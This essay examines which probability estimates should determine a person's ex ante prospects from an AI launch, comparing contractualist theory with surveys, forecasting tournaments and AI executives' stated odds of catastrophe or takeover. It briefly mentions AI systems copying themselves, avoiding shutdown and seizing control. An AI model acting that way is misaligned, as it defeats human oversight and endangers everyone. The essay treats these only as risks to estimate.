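# Which Probabilities Set a Person's Prospects When Estimates of AI Catastrophe Diverge

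## What a person's prospects are and why they need a probability

Someone who evaluates a risky act ex ante (Latin for "from before") considers what it offers each person it affects, one at a time, as things stand before anyone knows the outcome. What the act offers a person is her prospect, which consists of its possible outcomes for her and their probabilities. Philosophers and economists often summarise a prospect as the person's expected well-being, which they calculate by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. The rival approach, ex post evaluation, starts from how people will fare once the outcome is known.

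Health authorities reason ex ante when they approve a vaccine with a rare fatal side effect, judging it by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Some philosophers now apply the same reasoning to advanced AI, which could lengthen and improve people's lives but could also end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction, permanent disempowerment or mass death caused by AI. But a person's prospects depend on how probable each outcome is, and published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe run from near zero to near certainty. The same launch could greatly improve everyone's prospects on the lowest estimates and make them much worse on the highest.

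### Complaints and the two principles

Much of the recent work on prospects belongs to contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right if and only if one can justify it to every person. Each person may object only on her own behalf, and nobody may add up many people's objections to outweigh one person's graver objection, so no number of mild headaches outweighs a death. The right act is the one whose strongest objection is weaker than the strongest objection to any alternative.

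*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) describes how ex ante contractualism measures the strength of a person's objection to an act that might harm her. She multiplies each burden that might fall on her by its likelihood and adds the results. Her complaint, meaning her reason to object to the act, is therefore the harm discounted by its probability.

Johann Frick, who developed the view, illustrates it with a vaccination case that Rüger (2018) examines in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 has a 99.9 percent chance of leaving a child unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of failing completely, independently for each child. An ex post contractualist expects about a thousand deaths under Vaccine 2, gives full weight to the complaint of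 a child who dies, and picks Vaccine 1. An ex ante contractualist discounts that complaint to a thousandth of its strength and picks Vaccine 2. Rüger, who rejects Frick's view, values a child's life in full health at 10, a life with one paralysed leg at 8, and death at 0. For each child, Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 and Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99.

The calculation gives the same result for every child, so Vaccine 2 also satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) discuss a version of the principle on which one should choose an alternative if it has higher expected utility for every person than every other alternative. They report that a US task force relied on the principle in 2009 when it advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties, because it judged that the expected harms to each woman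 modestly outweighed the expected benefits. The principle yields no verdict when an act improves some people's prospects and worsens others', but ex ante contractualists can still reach one by comparing complaints.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve themselves think the principle fails in many cases. They imagine a stranger, Teresa, who can treat two children who are going blind. One medicine leaves both with a considerable impairment and a utility of 0.8 each. The other fully restores one child's sight (1) and leaves the other severely impaired (0.65), with even odds as to which. The second medicine gives each child a higher expected utility, 0.825. But Teresa gives extra weight to whoever ends up worse off, so she knows she would prefer the first medicine if she had full information, whichever child the second would leave severely impaired. It seems irrational for her to choose the second merely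 because she doesn't yet know which child that would be.

The argument has no force, as its authors point out, when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. Full information would then favour the gamble if it was going to succeed and the safe option if it was going to fail, and Teresa cannot tell in advance which will happen. Human extinction is such a case, at least as far as the harm is concerned. A leading objection to the ex ante Pareto principle therefore largely does not apply to the risk whose probability is most in dispute.

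### A worked example

Suppose that a company can launch a powerful AI system. If all goes well, a certain person gains 10 years of life. If the launch ends in catastrophe, she loses the 40 years she had left. Write p for the probability of catastrophe. Her expected gain in years is

10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p,

which is positive when p is below 20 percent and negative when p is above it. That 20 percent is her threshold probability, the point at which the gamble stops being worthwhile for her. If success would bring her only 2 extra years, her expected gain is 2 − 42p and the threshold drops to about 4.8 percent. In general, someone who stands to gain G years and lose L has a threshold of G/(G + L).

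| Probability of catastrophe | Expected gain if success adds 10 years | Expected gain if success adds 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +9.5 years | +1.6 years |
| 5% | +7.5 years | −0.1 years |
| 10% | +5 years | −2.2 years |
| 20% | 0 | −6.4 years |
| 50% | −15 years | −19 years |

These figures are invented. Their only job is to show how the verdict depends on p, and they recur throughout what follows.

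In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a calculation of the same form with far larger benefits. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would raise this to about 1,400 by holding everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of annihilation is below 97 percent. If success would raise the 40 years only to 60, his formula gives a threshold of one third.

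Both thresholds count every year of life as equally valuable, as the running example does. Bostrom concedes that most people do not value years that way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, even though it leaves their expected number of years unchanged. Later models in the same paper account for this, which makes waiting more attractive. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and objects that Bostrom never mentions their consent. Valuing the years differently changes the threshold but not p.

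Thresholds also differ from person to person. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are comfortable and secure. With the invented gain of 10 years, the threshold is about 67 percent for someone with 5 years left and 12.5 percent for a child with 70 years left. If these were the only two people, the ex ante Pareto principle would favour a launch only if p were below 12.5 percent.

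The act to which p applies also matters. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) calls the threshold the "Faust parameter", a term from Scott Aaronson, who puts his own at 2 percent for AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If each release carried an independent 2 percent risk, catastrophe would be more likely than not by the thirty-fifth release.

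### Why ordinary risks hide the question

A driver who goes out to buy milk puts pedestrians at some small risk of death, and hardly anyone asks whose estimate of that risk to use. Road deaths are numerous and their rate changes slowly, so the driver, the pedestrian, the insurer and the transport ministry can all consult the same counts and arrive at roughly the same number. They could still disagree, because one driver belongs to many groups (drivers of her age, drivers on that road, drivers on wet evenings), each with its own accident rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these groups the reference class problem. It is one reason to look for an account of permissible risk that does not require a figure for the individual, as Burri (2022) does in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*. For most everyday purposes, though,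 the candidate figures are all small and close together, so the choice among them rarely changes whether the risk is judged permissible.

No such record exists for AI. Häggström contrasts the release of a new AI model with a taxi driver's offer to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers can use that number to decide to refuse, but Häggström observes that there is no reliable estimate of the risk from releasing the model.

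The structure of the risk makes the problem worse. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, compares two ways of endangering forty million Californians. In one, a separate gun points at each person and has a one in forty million chance of firing, independently of the others. In the other, a gas drifts over the state with a one in forty million chance of turning toxic and killing everyone. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of deaths, which is one. The gas is a fully correlated risk, meaning that if it harms anyone exposed to it, it harms everyone exposed to it.

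Independent risks leave evidence of their size. If Vaccine 2 really failed 1 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent, a trial on a few thousand children would probably expose the mistake before the other children received it. Extinction allows no partial count. Up to the day it happens nobody has died of it, and that clean record fits a p of 1 percent for the next launch about as well as it fits a p of 30 percent. Nor can a person read her own chance off a rate in the population, since there is only one event, and her chance of dying in it is simply the disputed p. A mistake about p therefore distorts everyone's prospects in the same direction. (A catastrophe that killed only some people would be less tightly correlated, and each person's chance of death would be p multiplied by her chance of being among the victims.)

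Full correlation removes one complication. Mahtani shows in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that a person's prospects can depend on how one describes her. A doctor has one dose of medicine and will give it to whichever of two patients arrives first. The doctor knows that Ms Smith is already in the foyer, so "Ms Smith" is certain to get it, but he does not know that Ms Smith is Alice, so "Alice" has an even chance. When everyone shares one fate, the choice of description makes no difference to a person's risk, as Steuwer notes of the gas, and only the value of p is left to dispute.

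### What kind of probability, and whose

Most writers on prospects only briefly say which probabilities they use. Mahtani uses the decision-maker's credences, meaning her actual degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and calls this assumption important but "not controversial". A footnote suggests the alternative of using the probabilities a rational agent would have given the decision-maker's evidence. Rüger reports that Frick means probability based on what we know and leaves physical indeterminacy aside. Steuwer gives priority to objective chance. The choice would make little difference for a well-tested vaccine, but for an AI launch these probabilities could fall on opposite sides of 20 percent.

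Choosing the probabilities that set a person's prospects involves two questions that are easily confused. The first is what kind of probability counts: a degree of belief that somebody holds, a degree of belief that the evidence supports, or a feature of the world. The second is whose judgement counts. If actual beliefs count, we must still choose between the company's and the public's, and if evidence counts, we must still say whose evidence it is.

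Five kinds of probability could set a person's prospects. The developer's own credence is the one the decision-maker actually acts on. The beliefs of the people at risk are a candidate because their lives are at stake, though Mongin (2017) denies that people's unanimous preference for an option has any standing when they hold it for different reasons. Evidential probability is the degree of belief that a body of evidence supports, whatever anyone actually believes. A pooled estimate is a single figure computed by a stated rule from several people's estimates, usually experts'. Objective chance is a probability that belongs to the world and does not depend on anyone's opinion. If none of the five supplies a single number, a person's prospects are a range.

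### Three senses of "wrong"

Derek Parfit drew a distinction in *On What Matters* that helps to sort these candidates. *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that an act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong if the agent believed what the available evidence gives her decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. Someone who lets a baby keep a sweet without knowing it is poisoned does wrong only in the fact-relative sense. If she saw a warning on the wrapper but failed to take it in, she also does wrong in the evidence-relative sense.

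Suppose that a developer sincerely believes p is 1 percent, that the evidence supports 25 percent, and that the launch goes well. The person in the example could expect to gain 9.5 years by the developer's figure and to lose 2.5 by the evidence, and she in fact gained 10. If only her interests matter, the launch was wrong in the evidence-relative sense but not in the other two. The fact-relative verdict is no help beforehand, because anyone who knew all the facts would usually know the outcome too and would not need a probability, unless the outcome was still a matter of chance.

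The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine questions whether "wrong" has so many senses. It suggests that the word may have one sense, which people apply relative to different bodies of information. But it finds this unsatisfactory too, because whether a fact counts against an act depends on further facts, so it is hard to say what "wrong, given only what she knew" could mean. The essay's list of possible standpoints is still useful because it separates the evidence available from the evidence available to the agent. These differ when a company has test results that outsiders have not seen.

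The developer's credence fits belief-relative wrongness, evidential probability fits evidence-relative wrongness, and objective chance fits fact-relative wrongness, though more loosely. A pooled estimate is probably best understood as an attempt to approximate what the evidence supports. Parfit's scheme leaves out the beliefs of the people at risk, because its belief-relative sense concerns only the beliefs of the person who acts. This gap is awkward for contractualists, who defend Vaccine 2 on the ground that it was in each child's own interest at the time of the choice. Parents who believed that the vaccine failed one time in three would reply that, as far as they could tell, it was not.

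## How far estimates of AI catastrophe diverge and what they measure

Since 2022, researchers have asked AI scientists, people with a record of accurate forecasting, people who work on preventing human extinction and, most recently, AI models to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. The groups' median answers range from under 1 percent to 25 percent, and individual answers range from 0 to 100 percent. The person in the running example, who stands to gain 10 years or lose 40, should welcome the launch at the lowest of these estimates and object to it at the highest. But the respondents were often answering different questions, so only part of the range reflects disagreement.

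### The surveys of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute studies methods of forecasting, and its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answers questions in successive waves. In this wave, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. They gave separate probabilities for two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these figures:

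| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15 percent by 2100.

People who work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit on the subject estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 percent and their mean was 34 percent. Half answered between 14 and 50 percent, and all the answers fell between 5 and 95 percent.

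Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers to ask 241 language models from 33 developers how probable it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising for a typical model from 7 percent at the lowest prices to 13.2 percent at the highest. Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgements, since the models probably learned from published polls, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. If so, the models' agreement adds little evidence beyond the human estimates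 they learned from.

### Earlier studies and the attempt to settle the argument

Human answers to the same question varied far more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers answered this version. The median was 5 percent, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, and some respondents gave 0 or 100. In the running example, the expected gain is 7.5 years if p is 5 percent and 1.9 years if p is 16.2 percent, so the method used to combine the answers can matter as much as the answers themselves.

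From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out what people would think after debating the risks, which an ordinary survey doesn't measure. The 169 forecasters, a mix of superforecasters and experts on particular risks, worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win prizes for good ones. In a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12 percent among AI experts and 2.13 percent among superforecasters. As in LEAP, a catastrophe meant the death of 10 percent of people. For extinction, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000, the medians were 3 percent and 0.38 percent.

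Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on long-range questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. That pattern is weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely thinks the danger will arrive only with much more capable systems would forecast the same way. The believers also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, which is harder to explain by sincere belief about AI alone.

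The format may have been partly to blame. Former participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* complained of slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates. One reader pointed out that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

A smaller project in April and May 2023 removed some of these obstacles. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking, partly by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from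 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Little of that fall was due to the sceptics. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

### Different events, dates and conditions

Surveys that appear to concern the same "AI risk" cover quite different events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses all meaningful influence over its long-term future but may remain alive and prosperous. These outcomes can overlap, but no two are equivalent.

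These differences greatly affect an individual's prospects. The person in the running example would lose all 40 of her remaining years to extinction but might lose none to disempowerment, although she could lose other things she values. A figure for "extinction or disempowerment" does not show how much of the probability belongs to each. One respondent at the February summit put extinction below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment a significant possibility. LEAP's definition raises a different difficulty, because it includes a catastrophe that kills just over 10 percent of people and spares the rest. If everyone is equally exposed, a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe under that definition means a personal risk of death between 1 percent (if it kills a tenth of humanity) and 10 percent (if it kills everybody). Her expected gain from the launch would then range from 9.5 years at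 the lowest risk to 5 years at the highest.

The same groups in the tournament estimated both catastrophe and extinction, so their answers give a rough measure of how much the choice of event matters. The AI experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was less than a fifth of theirs. These differences are nearly as large as the gap between the two groups on catastrophe.

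High probabilities are common when the threshold for catastrophe is low enough. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Their scale counted a harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than 100 billion dollars. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts gave a probability above 10 percent that such harm would occur within five years if nobody took extra precautions. LEAP's estimate of 0.08 percent for 2030 is much lower, but it is for the death of more than 10 percent of humanity, which is over 800 million people, while a financial loss alone can meet the lower threshold. LEAP's experts also gave a high probability for a smaller harm, a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do 100 billion dollars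 of damage.

Estimates also depend on the period they cover. LEAP's figure for slow progress rises from 0.08 percent by 2030 to 2 percent by 2100. The 2050 forecast is more useful than the 2100 one to a person with 40 years left to live, since she would probably die of other causes before 2100. The general form of the 2023 question gave no date, so a respondent could have been thinking of a catastrophe several centuries away.

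Forecasts also differ in whether they cover all futures or only those in which somebody builds very powerful AI. After the tournament, the organisers asked how probable extinction would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms the world to a comparable degree. Among those who answered this follow-up survey, the condition raised the median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent for superforecasters and from 2 to 6 percent for AI experts.

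These surveys cover everything that all developers may do over decades, so none of them measures p in the running example, the probability that one particular launch ends in catastrophe. LEAP's two scenarios come closest to comparing acts, and the Forecasting Research Institute says that they partly identify the additional risk from rapid progress. Going by the medians, that additional risk is 4 percentage points by 2050 and 8 by 2100. This is only a rough guide to a choice, because a world in which AI happens to progress rapidly may also differ in other ways from one in which it progresses slowly. A forecaster who gives a higher figure for the rapid scenario may not think that speeding up AI would by itself add the whole difference.

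### Who answers, and how researchers ask

The summit attendees and the AI researchers answered almost the same question, about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The attendees' median was five times as high, even though their question covered a shorter period, ending in 2100. Selection is an obvious explanation, since few people make a career of preventing a disaster they think will never happen. The summit's organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leans towards people who already take the risk seriously.

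The other groups have leanings too. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup, and concern about AI is widespread in that movement. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Researchers who build AI may have chosen that career partly because they think the dangers are manageable. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Unfamiliarity could explain some low answers in a mass survey, but not those of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who had spent weeks on the material.

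A study from Harvard suggests how easily a newcomer's estimate can move. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk there, followed by a longer conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The survey also told them to assume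 that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which the 2023 question did not. So the audience's median of 70 percent and the AI researchers' 5 percent do not measure the same thing.

Small changes in wording can affect estimates even when the event stays the same. The 2023 survey asked its question in three versions: a general one, one limited to the next 100 years, and one that named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. The share of researchers who gave a probability of 10 percent or more ranged from 41.2 to 51.4 percent, depending on the version. The version that named a cause covers only some of the ways AI could destroy or disempower humanity, so consistent respondents should never give it a higher probability than the general one.

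The largest known effect of this kind comes from a side experiment to the tournament. Members of the public who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median answer of 5 percent, while others who answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave a median of 1 in 30 million. An employee of the institute, replying to a reader of its announcement, said that the size of the effect surprised the team but that it was probably smaller among the tournament's own forecasters, who had firmer views or more practice with probabilities. That seems plausible, but the experiment did not test those forecasters. Even a much smaller effect could change an expert's answer from 5 percent to a small fraction of 1 percent.

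### What remains when the questions match

The clearest way to find the real disagreement is to compare groups who answered the same question at the same time. The tournament and the adversarial collaboration allow several such comparisons. In the table, the superforecasters or sceptics always gave the lower figure, and the AI experts or the worried group gave the higher one.

| Event | Lower median | Higher median | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
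|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 (tournament) | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Extinction by 2100 (tournament) | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 (follow-up) | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 (follow-up) | 3% | 7% | 2.3 | 4 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (collaboration) | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 19.9 |
| Severe harm within 1,000 years (collaboration) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

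In the follow-up survey, the two groups' estimates of extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of nine without assuming AGI, by six when assuming it, and by little more than two when the deadline moved to 2200. Some of the original gap therefore reflected disagreement about timing. The last row shows the same convergence on a larger scale, for a Forecasting Research Institute question about a cluster of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and very low human well-being. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median worried participant expected this in 2045.

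This convergence is less useful for judging a person's prospects than it looks. The gap in expected well-being depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not their ratio, because each percentage point of p removes half a year in the running example. Assuming AGI brings the two groups' estimates of extinction closer in ratio, but it widens the difference from about 1.8 percentage points to 5, or from roughly 0.9 of a year to 2.5 years. Unless AI greatly extends the lives of people now alive, agreement about the next thousand years matters even less to them, because the sceptics place most of the danger after those people would be dead.

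The remaining disagreement seems to be mostly about how the world works. In the collaboration, both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100. They differed over how long AI would then take to move far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Different starting points lay behind these disputes. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with many theoretical steps.

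Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Why They Disagree* by analysing what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. They used language models to break the guests' statements into chains of premises, then looked for where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. On existential risk, about 40 percent of the root disagreements concerned causes, 26 percent forecasts, 19 percent current facts and 11 percent value judgements, although current facts made up nearly 39 percent of the premises. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether a failure could be put right afterwards.

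Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and people often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues addressed the second problem by having the models fill in missing premises, but this helps only to the extent that the models guessed correctly. Still, participants in the collaboration had weeks in which a clash of values could have surfaced, and it also found mainly disputes about causes and forecasts. If that is right, the disagreement is about p and would remain even if everyone agreed on how bad extinction is or how much an extra year of life is worth.

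The disagreement is also unlikely to go away soon. Participants in the collaboration searched for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had acquired dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants' own figures implied that learning the answer would, on average, shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

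### Track records on rare events

When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10 percent chance, about 10 percent of them happen. Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and thousands if the probabilities are very small. No one has such a record for human extinction. The nearest substitute is to see who did better on short-range questions and hope that the skill carries over to extinction.

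By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

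Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent. These errors somewhat weaken the case for the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe, since their estimate of extinction more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI by 2070. But even then, it was only 1 percent, so underestimating the speed of progress would explain only part of the difference between their estimates and the experts'.

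The institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero.

Because forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, the organisers scored long-range answers partly by how well each person predicted other participants' forecasts. People who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk, which seems to favour the sceptics. Among the five AI experts in the top fifth, the median for AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3 percent, against 12 percent for all AI experts. However, the superforecasters owed their advantage on this measure to predicting one another, as Hadshar points out, and people who often talk together may be good at that without knowing more about AI.

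Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. Suppose someone considers the collaboration's two final figures, the sceptics' 0.12 percent and the worried group's 20 percent, equally likely to be correct. The probability of no catastrophe by 2100 is 99.88 percent on the sceptics' figure and 80 percent on the worried group's. That outcome would therefore favour the sceptics' figure by only about 1.25 to 1, and should raise the person's confidence in it from 50 percent to about 56 percent.

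## The developer's own credence

Perhaps the simplest proposal is that a person's prospects depend on the beliefs of whoever imposes the risk. If the company that launches the AI system sincerely believes that p is 1 percent, the person in the running example can expect to gain 9.5 years and has no complaint. Mahtani computes prospects this way.

One argument for the proposal is that people can act only on what they believe. A company told to launch only if the risk is below 20 percent has to rely on its own estimate of the risk, and a rule that nobody can apply when choosing seems a poor guide. Blame also tends to depend on what a person believed. A nurse does not deserve blame for injecting what she has every reason to think is medicine if the factory mislabelled the vial, but she does deserve it for injecting what she takes to be poison, even if the vial holds only water.

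### The careless optimist

Suppose two companies have built identical systems. One spends a year on tests, finds worrying behaviour and concludes that p is 25 percent. The other runs no tests and believes that p is 1 percent. If the developer's belief sets prospects, the person in the example loses 2.5 years in expectation when the first company launches and gains 9.5 when the second does. She can then complain only about the company that ran tests, although both systems are equally dangerous to her.

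If the developer's own credence set people's prospects, the first company could remove her complaint without changing its system. It could dismiss the staff who ran the tests, lose their results and become optimistic again, and everyone's prospects would improve by 12 years. That can't be right, because nobody would be any safer.

A defender of the proposal can answer that carelessness is often a mistake by the optimist's own standards. Suppose a perfect test could reveal whether a launch would end in catastrophe. A company that puts p at 1 percent should expect the test to spare each person a 1 percent chance of losing 40 years, which is worth 0.4 years, or almost five months. So even this company has a good reason to test. But under the proposal, that reason weakens as the company's confidence grows, even if the confidence is unwarranted. At a p of 0.01 percent, the test is worth about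 a day and a half per person, and the company might reasonably decide to skip it.

One could also concede that the developer's credence does not settle whether the launch is permissible, and claim only that it settles whether the developer deserves blame. This is plausible, since we might forgive an engineer for an honest miscalculation and still think that the bridge should never have opened. To a contractualist in particular, "we sincerely believed you would be fine" sounds more like an excuse than a justification.

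Even blame depends on more than what someone believes. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who doubts his old ship is safe but talks himself out of his doubts, and sincerely trusts the ship by the time it sails, full of emigrants. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths, and thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to that belief on the evidence before him.

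People can act only on what they believe, but that is true whatever the right standard is. A shopkeeper can obey the law only as she understands it, but her understanding doesn't determine what the law is.

### What heads of AI companies have said

The best-known figure comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In a 2023 interview, he gave a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Shontell (2026) still attributed that range to him in September 2026, in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*.

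Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, called the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low" on 30 July but declined to give even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Shontell's *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (2026) describes an interview published in October in which he said that a 10 percent risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not. He told a Politico podcast that the world should "accept risks that we understand" but not "the really catastrophic risk" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, 2026).

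In March 2025, Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, put the chance that AI would annihilate humanity at 10 to 20 percent. In September 2026 he told China Media Group that a good outcome was about 90 percent likely and a bad one 10 percent (reported by the Russian outlet Life.ru in *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed an open letter on extinction risk from AI in May 2023, as did Altman and Amodei, but signing did not commit him to any particular probability.

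The highest recent figures come from Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, reports that Christiano told a lecture audience there was a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop them from living normally, because they were dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage. He put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

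The table treats each figure as if it were p in the running example. The last column shows how many extra years a successful launch would have to give someone with 40 years left for her to break even.

| Speaker and date | Stated probability | Expected gain if success adds 10 years | Extra years needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | +5 to −2.5 years | 4.4 to 13.3 |
| Musk, March 2025 | 10–20% | +5 to 0 years | 4.4 to 10 |
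| Musk, September 2026 | 10% | +5 years | 4.4 |
| Altman, July 2026 | "very low" | No figure given | No figure given |
| Christiano, November 2026 | About 20% within a year | 0 years | 10 |
| Christiano, if development is as fast as possible | About 50% | −15 years | 40 |

Amodei's range spans the 20 percent threshold, so his credence does not determine whether the launch is good for her. If success would add only 2 years, she would expect to lose from the launch at every numerical estimate in the table.

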